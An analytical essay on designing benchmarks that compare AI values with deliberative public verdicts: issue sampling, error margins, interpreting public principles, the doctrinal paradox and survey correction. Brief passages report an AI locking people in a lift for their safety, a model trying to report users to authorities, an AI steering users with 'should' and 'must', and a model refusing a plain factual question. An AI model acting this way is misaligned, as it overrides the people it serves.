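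An entry for deliberation should be a question that a person can answer without first asking which part of it is meant. "AI regulation", one of Röttger and colleagues' 212 issues, is too broad, since someone can favour safety tests and oppose licences. An entry is too narrow if the answer to a neighbouring question nearly always settles it. A two-level list, with proposals grouped under topics, makes it easier to avoid both problems, matches how deliberative polls work, and helps with the error calculation below.

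Different wordings of a question count as one issue, but the evaluator still needs several of them, because asking only once would measure the wording as much as the AI. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, they collected passages arguing for and against, along with ten neutral ones, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. They found that 88% of the variation in that measure was between differently worded prompts for the same model, language and topic.

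### What the weights should measure

Counting every issue equally is also a choice of weights. Anthropic averaged its 150 political topics equally and acknowledged that weights based on public opinion or some other measure of importance might be better.

Weighting issues by frequency suits a claim about what a typical user encounters, but it lets a few common issues dominate. In Anthropic's study of conversations, the five most common values each appeared in 14% to 23% of subjective conversations, while three quarters of all the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04%. "Professionalism" would count hundreds of times as much as most other values, including many that people disagree about.

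Weighting by stakes corrects for this. Some Claude users asked about medication doses, infant care and ways to immigrate, and Anthropic found that some people had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Harm can also build up slowly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which an AI told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers, and the users adopted its standards as their own. But stakes are hard to grade. In one outside study that Anthropic reports, over half of conversations involved handing the AI a task that affects other people or is hard to undo, so that category is too broad to distinguish much between issues. Deciding which harms count most is also a value judgment. A builder could ask a deliberating group to set these weights before anyone draws the issues.

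Disagreement between AI systems is a third possible basis for choosing issues, useful for finding problems but distorting to averages. Zhang and colleagues scored the replies of 12 models from 0 to 6 for how far they favoured each of two conflicting values, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules of conduct, changing only the choice of scenarios. All five models complied in 76% of randomly chosen scenarios, 39% of those where the 12 models disagreed strongly, and 18% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. Choosing by disagreement also misses errors that every AI shares. Triedman and Shmatikov found that all their models always supported the view that AI is good for society. A builder looking for disagreement would pass over that question, although a company's AI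 has an obvious conflict of interest on it.

A builder can choose a larger share of the disputed issues for deliberation and still get a fair average by weighting each group's result by its share of the list. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 issues on a list are disputed. The builder draws 20 of them and 20 of the other 1,800, and the AI agrees with 40% of the verdicts in the disputed group and 85% in the other. The plain average is 62.5%, but the disputed issues are only 10% of the list, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 85% = 80.5%.

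### Random, stratified and hand-picked issues

In a simple random draw, every issue has the same chance of selection, so the builder can extend the result to the whole list and easily calculate the error. But a small draw can miss a whole domain. If 12% of the issues on a list are about relationships, a random draw of twelve issues will include none of them about 22% of the time.

Stratified selection prevents this. The builder divides the list into groups called strata, such as health, work and public policy, and draws at random within each one:

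estimated agreement = sum over strata of (share of the list × average agreement in the stratum)

Grouping the issues by domain and choosing some at random from each allows conclusions about the whole list and, if enough are chosen from each domain, about individual domains. It also reduces the error in the overall estimate when the AI does much better in some domains than in others. Each domain needs at least two chosen issues, because variation within a domain can't be estimated from one result.

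The number of issues drawn from each group doesn't have to match that group's share of the list. In its later study of values across languages, Anthropic sampled equally from three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. This design works well for comparing Arabic with English, but the results would need reweighting to describe the average user, since a plain average gives the twentieth most common language as much influence as the most common one.

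Hand-picked issues support conclusions only about those issues. Hewitt and colleagues chose theirs from recent polls on subjects that had not changed much since. They acknowledge that this meant including some proposals, such as those on chatbots, that may not be the most important to public debate. The choice was reasonable for trying out a new method, but their result is not an estimate for AI values in general, whatever its margin of error. A larger design can still include some hand-picked issues. If a few issues are so dangerous that the builder wants a verdict on each of them regardless of the draw, they can form a separate stratum in which every issue is selected.

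### How many issues an average needs

With K issues drawn independently from a long list, the 95% margin of error of an average is

margin = 1.96 × s ÷ √K

where s is the standard deviation of the score from one issue to the next. If the score is simply agreement or disagreement, and the true rate of agreement is p, then s = √(p × (1 − p)). For a true agreement of 80%, s is 0.4.

Twelve independent issues then give a margin of 1.96 × 0.4 ÷ √12, or about 23 percentage points. An evaluator could not tell an AI that agrees with the public 80% of the time from one that agrees 60% of the time. The formula is only approximate for so few issues, and here it gives an impossible upper limit of 103%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives a range of about 52% to 94%. A margin of 5 points would need (1.96 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05)², or about 246 issues. If the list has only 2,000 issues,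 about 220 are enough, because the sample is a sizeable part of the list.

Proposals within a topic are not independent, because an AI that agrees with the deliberators about wind power probably agrees with them about solar power too. If m is the average number of proposals per topic and r is the correlation between results within a topic, then

effective number of issues = number of proposals ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

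The benchmark that Hewitt and colleagues built has 65 proposals in 12 topics, so m is about 5.4. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the proposals count as about 28 independent issues, and the margin is about 15 points. The correlation is a guess, so the margin could differ. It would be 12 points at a correlation of 0.1 and 19 points at 0.6. A builder can estimate the correlation once there are results from several topics.

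| What the builder has | Counts as | Margin at 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 independent issues | 12 | ±23 points |
| 65 proposals in 12 topics | about 28 | ±15 points |
| Any number of proposals in 12 topics | at most 40 | ±12 points at best |
| 65 independent issues | 65 | ±10 points |
| 246 independent issues | 246 | ±5 points |

The last three rows of the table show why adding topics helps more than adding proposals. With a correlation of 0.3, twelve topics can't count as more than 40 issues, however many proposals the participants rate. Reaching ±5 points with polls of the same design would take about 106 topics. At an estimated £13,000 to £37,000 per topic, that would cost £1.4 million to £3.9 million, excluding recruitment surveys and control groups.

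All these margins are valid only if the builder drew the topics at random. If the builder picked the 12 topics by hand, ±15 points doesn't measure how uncertain the result is.

Organisers sometimes try to improve a benchmark by recruiting more people, which barely helps. Suppose the score is the gap between the AI's rating and the group's average on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 2, and individual participants' ratings vary with a standard deviation of 3. With K issues and n people deliberating on each, the margin of the average gap is

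margin = 1.96 × √(2² ÷ K + 3² ÷ (K × n))

| | 200 people per issue | 2,000 people per issue |
|---|---|---|
| 12 issues | ±1.14 | ±1.13 |
| 24 issues | ±0.80 | ±0.80 |

Recruiting ten times as many participants reduces the margin by 0.01, while deliberating on twice as many issues reduces it by about 0.34. The formula assumes that different people rate each issue. If the same 200 people rate all twelve, the margin could be as high as 1.21, and recruiting 2,000 would bring it down to 1.14. Adding participants makes each verdict more reliable, which matters when support is close to 50% and a few votes decide the majority, but it doesn't provide any information about issues that nobody discussed.

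A builder who cannot hold deliberations on 100 topics can deal with the wide margins of error in two ways. They can compare AI systems with each other instead of scoring each alone. If two systems face the same issues, the issues where both agree with the verdict, or both disagree, cancel out, and the margin of error on the difference between their scores is often smaller. They can also use proxies that are easier to obtain for verdicts on the rest of the list, which can reduce the error if the proxies predict real verdicts well.

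### Who controls the agenda

Anyone who can choose the issues after seeing how an AI answers them can determine its score. Suppose an AI agrees with considered public opinion on 1,600 of 2,000 issues. Its developer could pick 65 of those 1,600 and report complete agreement, while a competitor could pick 65 of the other 400 and report no agreement. They could do this without falsifying any verdicts. They wouldn't need to know the verdicts in advance either, because ordinary surveys would give a fair idea of most of them.

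Leaving out a few topics has a smaller effect but is much harder to object to. Amayuelas and colleagues had a model judge whether replies arguing for and against each position were equally helpful. Across the 14 topics, 85.5% of pairs passed, but only 60% to 75% did on gender, immigration and climate change. Dropping those three topics would raise the average to around 90%. A developer could give a respectable reason for each omission, but an omission can still make an AI look better even when the reason is good, as it was when Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration.

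The obvious remedy is to publish the list, the strata and the weights before anyone draws an issue, so that outsiders can object to what is missing. But outsiders can't easily check weights based on frequency, because the developers hold the data. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations each through a tool that shows only category totals. The company could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse its AI, but not for whether it liked them. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run. The researchers also had to test their categories on public chats first, and some of those categories proved misleading for Claude. So outsiders can check a developer's frequencies, at least roughly, if the developer agrees.

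If the list is published, a developer could adjust its AI to the questions on it. This would be laborious with 2,000 issues and few verdicts, but the risk is much greater once the developer knows which 12 topics will count. Testing a version of the AI that was fixed before the draw largely removes this greater risk.

A random draw prevents the developer from making the final choice of issues. An independent body can number the issues and announce how it will use the next national lottery result to select from them. A draw cannot correct a slanted list, however. It will also pick some dull or unsuitable issues, and replacing them afterwards would bring back the discretion it was meant to remove. Unsuitable issues should therefore be removed from the list before the draw, with a published reason.

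Participants can also add issues, or at least reject them. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants answered a question only if they had rated it at least 4 for importance, for cultural distinctiveness and for how likely it was to arise in real life. The four communities chose different situations, which is evidence against letting one team of experts decide what matters everywhere. But participants chose from candidates that researchers and a language model had prepared, so they could not add what was missing. Members of the Snohomish assembly were able to add what was missing when they wrote their own recommendations on data centres.

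Issues that participants add have no briefing, and they come from the most motivated participants. An organiser could put these issues on the list for the next draw, or reserve a fifth of the places for them and report those results separately. I would not let them replace the random part of the sample, because the error formula would no longer apply.

The public list deserves the most effort of these remedies. A fair draw is easy to arrange and check, but it can't select issues about personal advice if the list omits them.

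### Signs of a bad sample

Without running a new deliberation, an evaluator can check whether a finished benchmark has any empty strata. In the benchmark of Hewitt and colleagues, for example, the strata for health, careers and relationships would be empty. Weighting cannot fix this, because an empty stratum has no results to weight. An accurate report would describe the score as covering only US policy and the conduct of chatbots.

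The evaluator can also quickly recalculate the score with different weights. If the score is 82% by count, 80% by frequency and 79% by stakes, the choice of weights hardly matters. If it falls from 82% to 63%, the AI does much worse on some part of the list, and the separate results for each domain are more useful than any average. Two AI systems can also swap ranks when the weights change, and then their ranking mostly reflects the choice of weights. Large swings can come from chance alone if a heavily weighted stratum has only two or three issues, so the evaluator should check how many issues each stratum has before interpreting a swing.

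The hardest problem to spot is a benchmark that contains only issues with existing briefing material. Organisers have a strong reason to prefer these issues, because existing material saves them much of the cost of design and research. But the issues tend to be established public debates on which developers have probably already tested their systems, so the sample may make an AI look better than it is. An evaluator should ask for the original draw and the reason each missing issue was dropped. If the organisers wrote some briefings from scratch, comparing the AI's agreement on those issues with its agreement on the rest gives a rough estimate of the bias.

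## Extending agreed principles to cases nobody deliberated on

Deliberating on even a well-chosen set of topics leaves most questions on a long list without a verdict. Principles seem to address this, because one agreed principle can apply to thousands of questions. Suppose 240 of the 2,000 questions on a list are about family and relationships, and a group has agreed that an AI should set out each option before recommending one. If that principle settles all 240, one verdict covers 12% of the list.

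Whether the principle does settle them depends on who applies it, and on whether the group would have accepted the results.

### From a principle to a ruling

A user who is quarrelling with a sister over an inheritance might ask an AI to draft a firm letter to her. Applying the principle to this request raises questions that the group did not answer when it approved the principle. Someone has to decide whether a request for a letter counts as a request for advice and, if it does, whether one line suggesting mediation is enough to set out another option. If the group separately agreed that an AI should do what users ask, someone also has to decide which principle takes priority.

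He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this process with American law. Courts interpret rules too, but precedents, appeals and records of what the legislature intended limit their freedom to do so. The authors found no comparable limits in the way developers train AI systems on written principles. A benchmark that relies on principles has the same gap:

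| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Proposing principles and voting on them | Participants |
| Selecting, merging and rewording them | Organisers |
| Deciding whether a principle applies to a case | Evaluator or judge model |
| Deciding what it requires, and which principle wins a conflict | Evaluator or judge model |
| Comparing the AI's answer with the ruling | Evaluator or judge model |

The public chooses the principles but does not control how they are applied to cases nobody deliberated on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the same concern about training, where an AI system given a very general principle, such as doing what is good for humanity, must decide what the principle means. Rules of interpretation help only partly, because they need interpreting too.

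He and colleagues measured how much interpreters differ. They adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its AI, Claude, and had five other models judge whether replies in 1,000 real chats complied with each. For 20 of the principles, the five judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the chats. Even a little disagreement can produce this result, since five independent judges who each gave the less common answer 13% of the time would fail to be unanimous in half of all cases. But for two principles, the judges were split in more than 85% of chats, compared with the 94% expected if each had answered by tossing a coin. One of the two required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

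Some of this disagreement probably arises because some principles don't apply to the chats being judged. The chats were a random sample, and a reply about spreadsheet formulas neither respects nor violates a principle about equality. He et al. point out that the usual training method never checks whether a principle applies, so a benchmark should let its interpreters answer "does not apply".

Telling all five model judges to interpret principles in the same way, for instance narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed principles. A builder should give such instructions, but judges that agree can still be wrong. Without instructions, the models tended to read principles broadly, and a group may have meant its principle narrowly.

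### When the public wrote the principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to base an AI's behaviour on public principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

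The organisers then made several decisions that participants never saw. They removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. They chose that cut-off so the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list, because they thought this would make training more likely to work. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

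One of the statements removed from the 2023 exercise was that the AI should report illegal activity, which a chatbot couldn't do at the time. He et al. mention that a later Claude model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities. Whether an AI should do this is therefore now a practical question, and the 2023 exercise doesn't answer it.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists all 75 principles. Some give almost no guidance, such as the instructions to choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". Others conflict. If a user wants help getting round an absurd rule, an evaluator could defend helping by citing the principle that favours being "as helpful to the user as possible", or defend refusing by citing the one that favours being "as law abiding as possible".

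A clear principle can also have consequences its supporters never imagined. One of the 75 principles, which echoes Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, tells the AI not to let a human being come to harm through inaction. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Asimov's laws during an epidemic lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in for their own safety.

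Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles, keeping everything else the same. In this training, a model criticises and revises its answers using one randomly chosen principle at a time. It then learns from another model's choices between pairs of answers, and those choices are also based on randomly chosen principles. Nobody tells the model being trained or the model choosing between answers how to weigh one principle against another.

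The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about equally well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, apparently because it declined to give opinions more often. This is not necessarily a failure, since people may want an AI to be impartial, but the same model can score differently on a benchmark of principles and a benchmark of opinions.

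Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. They also note that participants did not deliberate, and that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. The raters who compared the two models came from a commercial platform, and nobody asked the 1,002 participants whether they approved of the answers their principles had produced, which is what a benchmark builder would most like to know.

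### How well written rules match people's choices

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes closer to checking this, although the company wrote the rules itself. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 requests where the best answer was debatable. They ranked four answers to each request and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its AI systems. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and admitting uncertainty. People and the model disagreed mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

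For a benchmark, 80% agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the errors are concentrated in the contested areas where an evaluator most needs a standard. The model may also have predicted people's choices without much help from the rules. OpenAI had previously trained it on data about human preferences, and the company acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Having the same model rank the answers without seeing the rules would help test this. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, the rules would have added only two percentage points.

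These people worked alone, without a balanced briefing, discussion or experts to question, so their rankings are closer to survey answers than to the results of deliberation. OpenAI notes that they judged each request in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give people more context and time. Deliberation could have moved their views closer to the Model Spec or further from it.

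OpenAI also used the disagreements to propose changes to its rules. It proposed clearer wording where people wanted what it had already intended, and considered changing the principle where they wanted something different. A researcher and an automated system each inferred proposals from the rankings and explanations. Only the researcher noticed that people would want an AI to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But neither method included asking participants whether they endorsed the final wording, and OpenAI accepts that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

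### From judgments on cases to rules

A builder can also collect reactions to particular cases and look for rules in them, instead of starting with principles. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did this in *CoVal*, with requests and participants from the same OpenAI project. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request, chosen to be compatible with each other.

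Some of the criteria conflict. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive average ratings both to leaving out religious commentary and to including relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps neither criterion. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it, so a positive average can reflect just one person's rating.

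Even detailed criteria need interpreting. In another request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion was that the answer should affirm same-sex relationships as equally legitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat suggested a script with a blank for the family's own belief. The scoring counted the criterion as met, though a stricter judge would have marked it unmet.

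Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by producing new answers to 140 of the original requests. Each rater ranked three answers per request: the earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. Of the 982 raters, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. In both groups, the answer that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the order of about 75% of pairs in the raters' combined rankings.

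The second figure is higher mainly because individuals disagree with one another. If a typical person sides with the crowd on 70% of pairs, scores that matched the crowd perfectly would match individuals' choices only 70% of the time. Scores that matched the crowd on 75% of pairs would match individuals' choices about 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. The comparison with the crowd is more relevant for a benchmark that records a group's judgment. But the 75% may not hold for other sets of answers. On the four original answers to each request, the match was only 61% with the full criteria and 58% with the shorter version, though the two studies are hard to compare because the answers differed.

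This is decent evidence that criteria collected from one group can help judge new answers and that they work for new raters. It isn't evidence about new issues, because every request in the test already had its own criteria. An instruction to mention how polygyny affects gender equality helps with a question about polygyny in rural Senegal but not with one about an inheritance. To cover new issues, someone would have to find general rules behind the specific criteria. The dataset is public, so a builder could try this without collecting new data, by deriving general rules from 800 of the requests and using them to predict people's rankings for the other 186. Success would show only that the rules predict preferences formed without deliberation.

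### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

Even when a group deliberates, states its principles clearly and agrees on how to interpret them, its majority votes can logically imply a ruling that most members reject. Suppose three people are discussing whether an AI should argue for a carbon tax. They all agree that it should do so only if the evidence clearly favours the tax and the dispute is mainly about facts.

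| | Does the evidence clearly favour the tax? | Is the dispute mainly about facts? | Should the AI argue for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, and two of the three people accept each premise. An evaluator who saw only the votes on the premises would conclude that the group wants the AI to argue for the tax, but two of its three members do not.

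Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise in courts with several judges. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue in *The One and the Many* that neither counting votes on the issues nor counting votes on the outcome is always better. List and Pettit (2002) give a more extreme example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, where a company's workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each of the three premises for doing so has majority support, but every worker rejects the conclusion.

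They also prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method of combining judgments can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them if the method accepts every possible set of consistent individual views, treats all people equally and applies the same rule to every proposition. The result applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

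How much this matters for a benchmark depends on the size of the majorities. If m premises each have support from a share p of the group, the share that accepts all of them is at least

1 − m × (1 − p)

If 60% of participants accept each of two premises, as few as 20% may accept both. If 80% accept each, at least 60% must accept both, so a majority would also support a conclusion that follows from them, as long as they reason consistently. With three premises at 80%, the guaranteed share falls to 40%. Long chains of reasoning from premises with modest majority support are therefore unsafe, even if every step is logically valid.

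A deliberative poll can often avoid this uncertainty because it records each person's ratings, so the builder can count how many people accepted every premise instead of working from totals. An assembly that publishes only the vote on each recommendation doesn't allow this, so a builder who commissions one should ask for anonymous individual ballots.

List and Pettit describe several ways for a group to escape the paradox, and a benchmark can use some of them more easily than a government can. One is to accept only propositions with very large majorities and leave the rest undecided. They warn that this would leave most groups unable to act, but a benchmark can leave issues unanswered and simply cover fewer of them. Another is to hope that deliberation brings people's views closer together. Majority votes are consistent if members can be ordered along a single scale so that, for each proposition,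 everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. Chang and colleagues found that in the 2023 forum on chatbots, gaps between people who used chatbots and people who did not generally narrowed after deliberation. That is encouraging, but narrower gaps between two groups don't guarantee that individual views fit a single scale.

### Recording principles, cases or both

The paradox is a good reason to record verdicts on both principles and cases. Without verdicts on cases, the evaluator has to guess what the group would accept, but those verdicts are little help with a new case unless the group has also agreed on a principle. If the group has voted directly on a case, its verdict should decide that case even when the principle implies a different answer. The principle is useful for cases the group has not voted on, but the benchmark should label those answers as inferred because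 they have less authority than an actual verdict.

This order of priority is debatable. A group that cares more about treating similar cases alike than about any single result would want its principle to prevail. Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges facing the paradox discuss which method to use and then vote on it, considering whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more and how serious the consequences are. Organisers can adapt this by showing participants any conflict between their votes and asking which vote the benchmark should follow. This takes a few minutes and lets participants, rather than the evaluator, make an important choice.

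Case verdicts also help evaluators interpret principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends supplementing an AI's principles with human decisions on cases from a wide range of contexts and cultures. In a benchmark, these decisions would work as precedents. If the group ruled that the letter to the sister needed no list of options, an evaluator could reasonably treat a letter to a landlord the same way. Somebody still has to judge which past case is most similar, but others can check that decision against the precedents.

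### Deliberating on principles and test cases together

A group that sees test cases while it is still discussing a principle can correct the principle before voting on it. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PolicyCraft*, tested this in two university classes whose 68 students were writing rules on the use of AI in their coursework. They randomly divided each class in two. One half used software for proposing, discussing and voting on both rules and concrete cases, and the other half used a version without the cases. After three days, the students voted on the results.

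| | With cases | Rules only |
|---|---|---|
| First class: rules with majority support | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Second class: rules with majority support | 8 of 11 (73%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |

The benefit was less uniform than the percentages suggest. In the second class, the group with cases produced only one more successful rule than the other group, and its percentage was higher mostly because it proposed fewer rules that failed. Only four groups took part, and the software with cases also included AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, so the cases may not account for all of the benefit. Still, students who had used that software found it easier to understand why others disagreed, which is a plausible reason for the greater support.

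Kuo and colleagues did not test whether the rules gave acceptable results in cases the students had never discussed. They cite earlier research on online moderation in which people agreed with general rules but became frustrated when the rules were applied to situations they hadn't considered. Working through some cases should reduce such surprises, but the benefit for new cases is still an assumption.

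In a deliberative poll, a builder could add eight test cases to each principle, drawn at random from the part of the issue list it is meant to cover. At ten minutes each, the cases would take 80 minutes, about half the time each topic received in the 2023 forum. Participants would rate the cases before the principle, so that they don't simply apply the principle to the cases. Because a poll's organisers fix the wording in advance, they should offer two or three versions of each principle, including one with the most likely exception.

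Organisers can remove some of the ambiguity in a principle before the event. In a study by He and colleagues, a model repeatedly reworded a principle to reduce disagreement among twelve simulated interpreters, and this made judgments more consistent. A builder could use the method to prepare drafts but should not use it after the vote, because the reworded text would not be the one the group approved.

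### Deciding when an AI should take a side

Some of the most useful principles concern how an AI should behave, especially whether it should take a side on an issue. If a group decides that AI systems should not argue for either side of party-political questions, the evaluator can check answers to those questions for balance without knowing what the public thinks about each one. If 800 of the 2,000 questions on a list were party-political, the builder could spend most of the deliberation budget on the other 1,200.

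People can deliberate on rules of this kind. Participants in the 2023 forum discussed which perspectives chatbots should draw on, and whether chatbots should discuss topics that some people might find offensive. A fuller deliberation on taking sides would offer more options than neutrality and advocacy. For each issue in a sample, participants could say whether an AI should argue for a position, give its view only if the user asks, present the arguments without a view, or decline to discuss it. They could then discuss what the choice should depend on, such as how settled the evidence is or whether the AI's developer stands to gain from the answer.

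Several of the public's principles from 2023 require impartiality, and one requires an AI to stick to facts rather than opinion. The model that Anthropic trained on them defended the moon landing as real and declined to answer political questions, so in effect the model's answers set the boundary between fact and opinion. That boundary is hard to draw because many questions mix the two. For example, whether a minimum wage destroys jobs and whether a partner's behaviour amounts to abuse are both partly factual questions. Test cases should include many such questions, because a principle that works only for clear cases like the moon landing and abortion adds little.

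A group might also choose neutrality everywhere because it seems safe. That would be a poor standard for personal advice. Someone who asks whether to take a job abroad may want a recommendation, and a list of considerations can fail to help them. Asking the group about politics, health, work and family separately would prevent a preference for neutrality in politics from deciding its answers on the other topics.

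Even when deliberators decide that an AI should be neutral, grading it is not easy. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that replies to neutral questions can still favour one side through the choice of arguments. The evaluator needs a measure of balance, and the builder should choose that measure before seeing any answers.

### Testing inferred rulings against held-out verdicts

A builder can test whether a principle can stand in for deliberation. The builder uses the principle to predict how a group would rule on issues it has not yet discussed, then has the group deliberate on those issues and compares its rulings with the predictions.

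The builder first fixes the text of the principles, the instructions for interpreting them and who will interpret them. An independent person then draws issues at random from the issues the principles are meant to cover. At least three interpreters, working separately, record for each issue whether the principles support a position, conflict with it or don't settle it. The builder stores these rulings with someone outside the project. A new representative group then deliberates on the issues without seeing the principles or the rulings, and its judgments are the held-out verdicts.

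The pass mark has to be set before the results are known, because almost any score can seem good enough afterwards. It should also be higher than someone could score by always guessing "in favour", which would be right 70% of the time if groups support 70% of the proposals put to them. A reasonable rule in that case is to require a score that a method with a true accuracy of 70% would reach less than 5% of the time. The costs below assume that each issue is polled online as a separate topic, at the £13,000 to £37,000 estimated earlier.

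| Held-out issues | Correct rulings needed | Chance of passing if the method is really 90% accurate | Cost of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 28% | £156,000–£444,000 |
| 20 | 18 | 68% | £260,000–£740,000 |
| 30 | 26 | 82% | £390,000–£1.1 million |
| 50 | 41 | 98% | £650,000–£1.9 million |

Twelve issues are too few, since even a very good method would usually fail the test. Thirty would make the test fair but expensive. Grouping several issues under each topic would reduce the cost, but related issues tend to succeed or fail together, so thirty issues in six topics would be weaker evidence than the table implies. A first step that would cost almost nothing is to test the principles on verdicts from past polls, provided the interpreters don't know the results. This could expose a bad principle, but it would cover only the subjects that past organisers chose.

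The builder should report unanswered issues separately. If the interpreters agree on a ruling for only 15 of 30 issues and get 14 of those right, the principles are accurate but cover only half the issues. Counting the other 15 as errors would understate the accuracy, and leaving them out would overstate the coverage. The builder should also decide in advance how to treat verdicts with support very close to 50%, because a second group might well have decided the other way. The simplest rule is to exclude any verdict whose support is within the margin of error of 50%, and to draw enough issues to make up for those excluded.

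If the principles fail, the errors may show where. The principles might work for questions about money and careers but not family, and the builder can then restrict them to money and careers. But the builder needs new verdicts to test the narrower version, because the held-out verdicts were already used to revise it.

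## Correcting cheaper surveys with deliberative verdicts

Surveys can cover the questions that principles leave unsettled, because pollsters can ask a representative sample about any issue without briefings, moderators or experts. But before using survey results in place of deliberative verdicts, a builder has to measure how far the two differ and correct for the difference.

### Surveying many issues and deliberating on a few

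The builder first surveys a representative sample on every issue on the list. They then draw some of those issues at random, hold deliberations on them, and compare each verdict with the survey's answer to the same question. The average gap becomes a correction for the whole list:

corrected average = survey average over all issues + average gap (verdict minus survey) on the deliberated issues

The correction can be applied to public support or to an AI's score. Suppose an AI agrees with the survey majority on 84% of 2,000 issues. On 40 issues drawn for deliberation, it agrees with the survey majority on 34 (85%) and with the deliberators' majority on 30 (75%). The second figure is 10 points lower, so subtracting 10 points from 84% gives a corrected score of 74% for the whole list.

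Unlike the deliberative shift, this gap is the difference between the verdict and a separate survey that may have reached different kinds of people, so it also corrects for a biased survey panel.

The idea goes back to double sampling, which *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) credits the statistician Jerzy Neyman with introducing in 1938. Researchers take a cheap measurement on a large sample and a related but expensive one on a smaller sample. Epidemiologists, for example, may have the age and sex of every patient but laboratory results for only a few. The formula above dates from 1976, when survey statisticians called it the difference estimator.

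*Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI; Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) brought the approach to machine learning, with a model's prediction as the proxy measurement. The method assumes nothing about how accurate the predictions are. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the 2023 formula for an average is identical to the one from 1976. The same correction therefore works whether the proxy is a survey or a model's guess at a verdict. A poor proxy makes the corrected average less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the builder drew the deliberated issues at random.

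### How much the survey adds

A weak survey should count for less than a strong one. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, describes a version that gives the cheap measurement a weight, w:

corrected average = verdict average on deliberated issues + w × (survey average on all issues − survey average on deliberated issues)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the survey. If r is the correlation between survey and verdict across issues, the best weight is r multiplied by the standard deviation of the verdicts and divided by that of the survey results. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with this weight, and many more surveyed issues than deliberated ones, the number of expensive measurements needed falls to about 1 − r² of what it would otherwise be. Each deliberated issue is then worth up to

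1 ÷ (1 − r²)

issues without a survey. The table applies this to an AI that agrees with 80% of verdicts. The third column assumes that the survey and the verdicts vary equally from issue to issue.

| r | Worth of each deliberated issue, best weight | Worth with a weight of 1 | Margin with 12 issues | Issues needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 1 | 1 | ±23 points | 246 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | ±22 points | 224 |
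| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | ±20 points | 184 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | ±16 points | 125 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | ±10 points | 47 |

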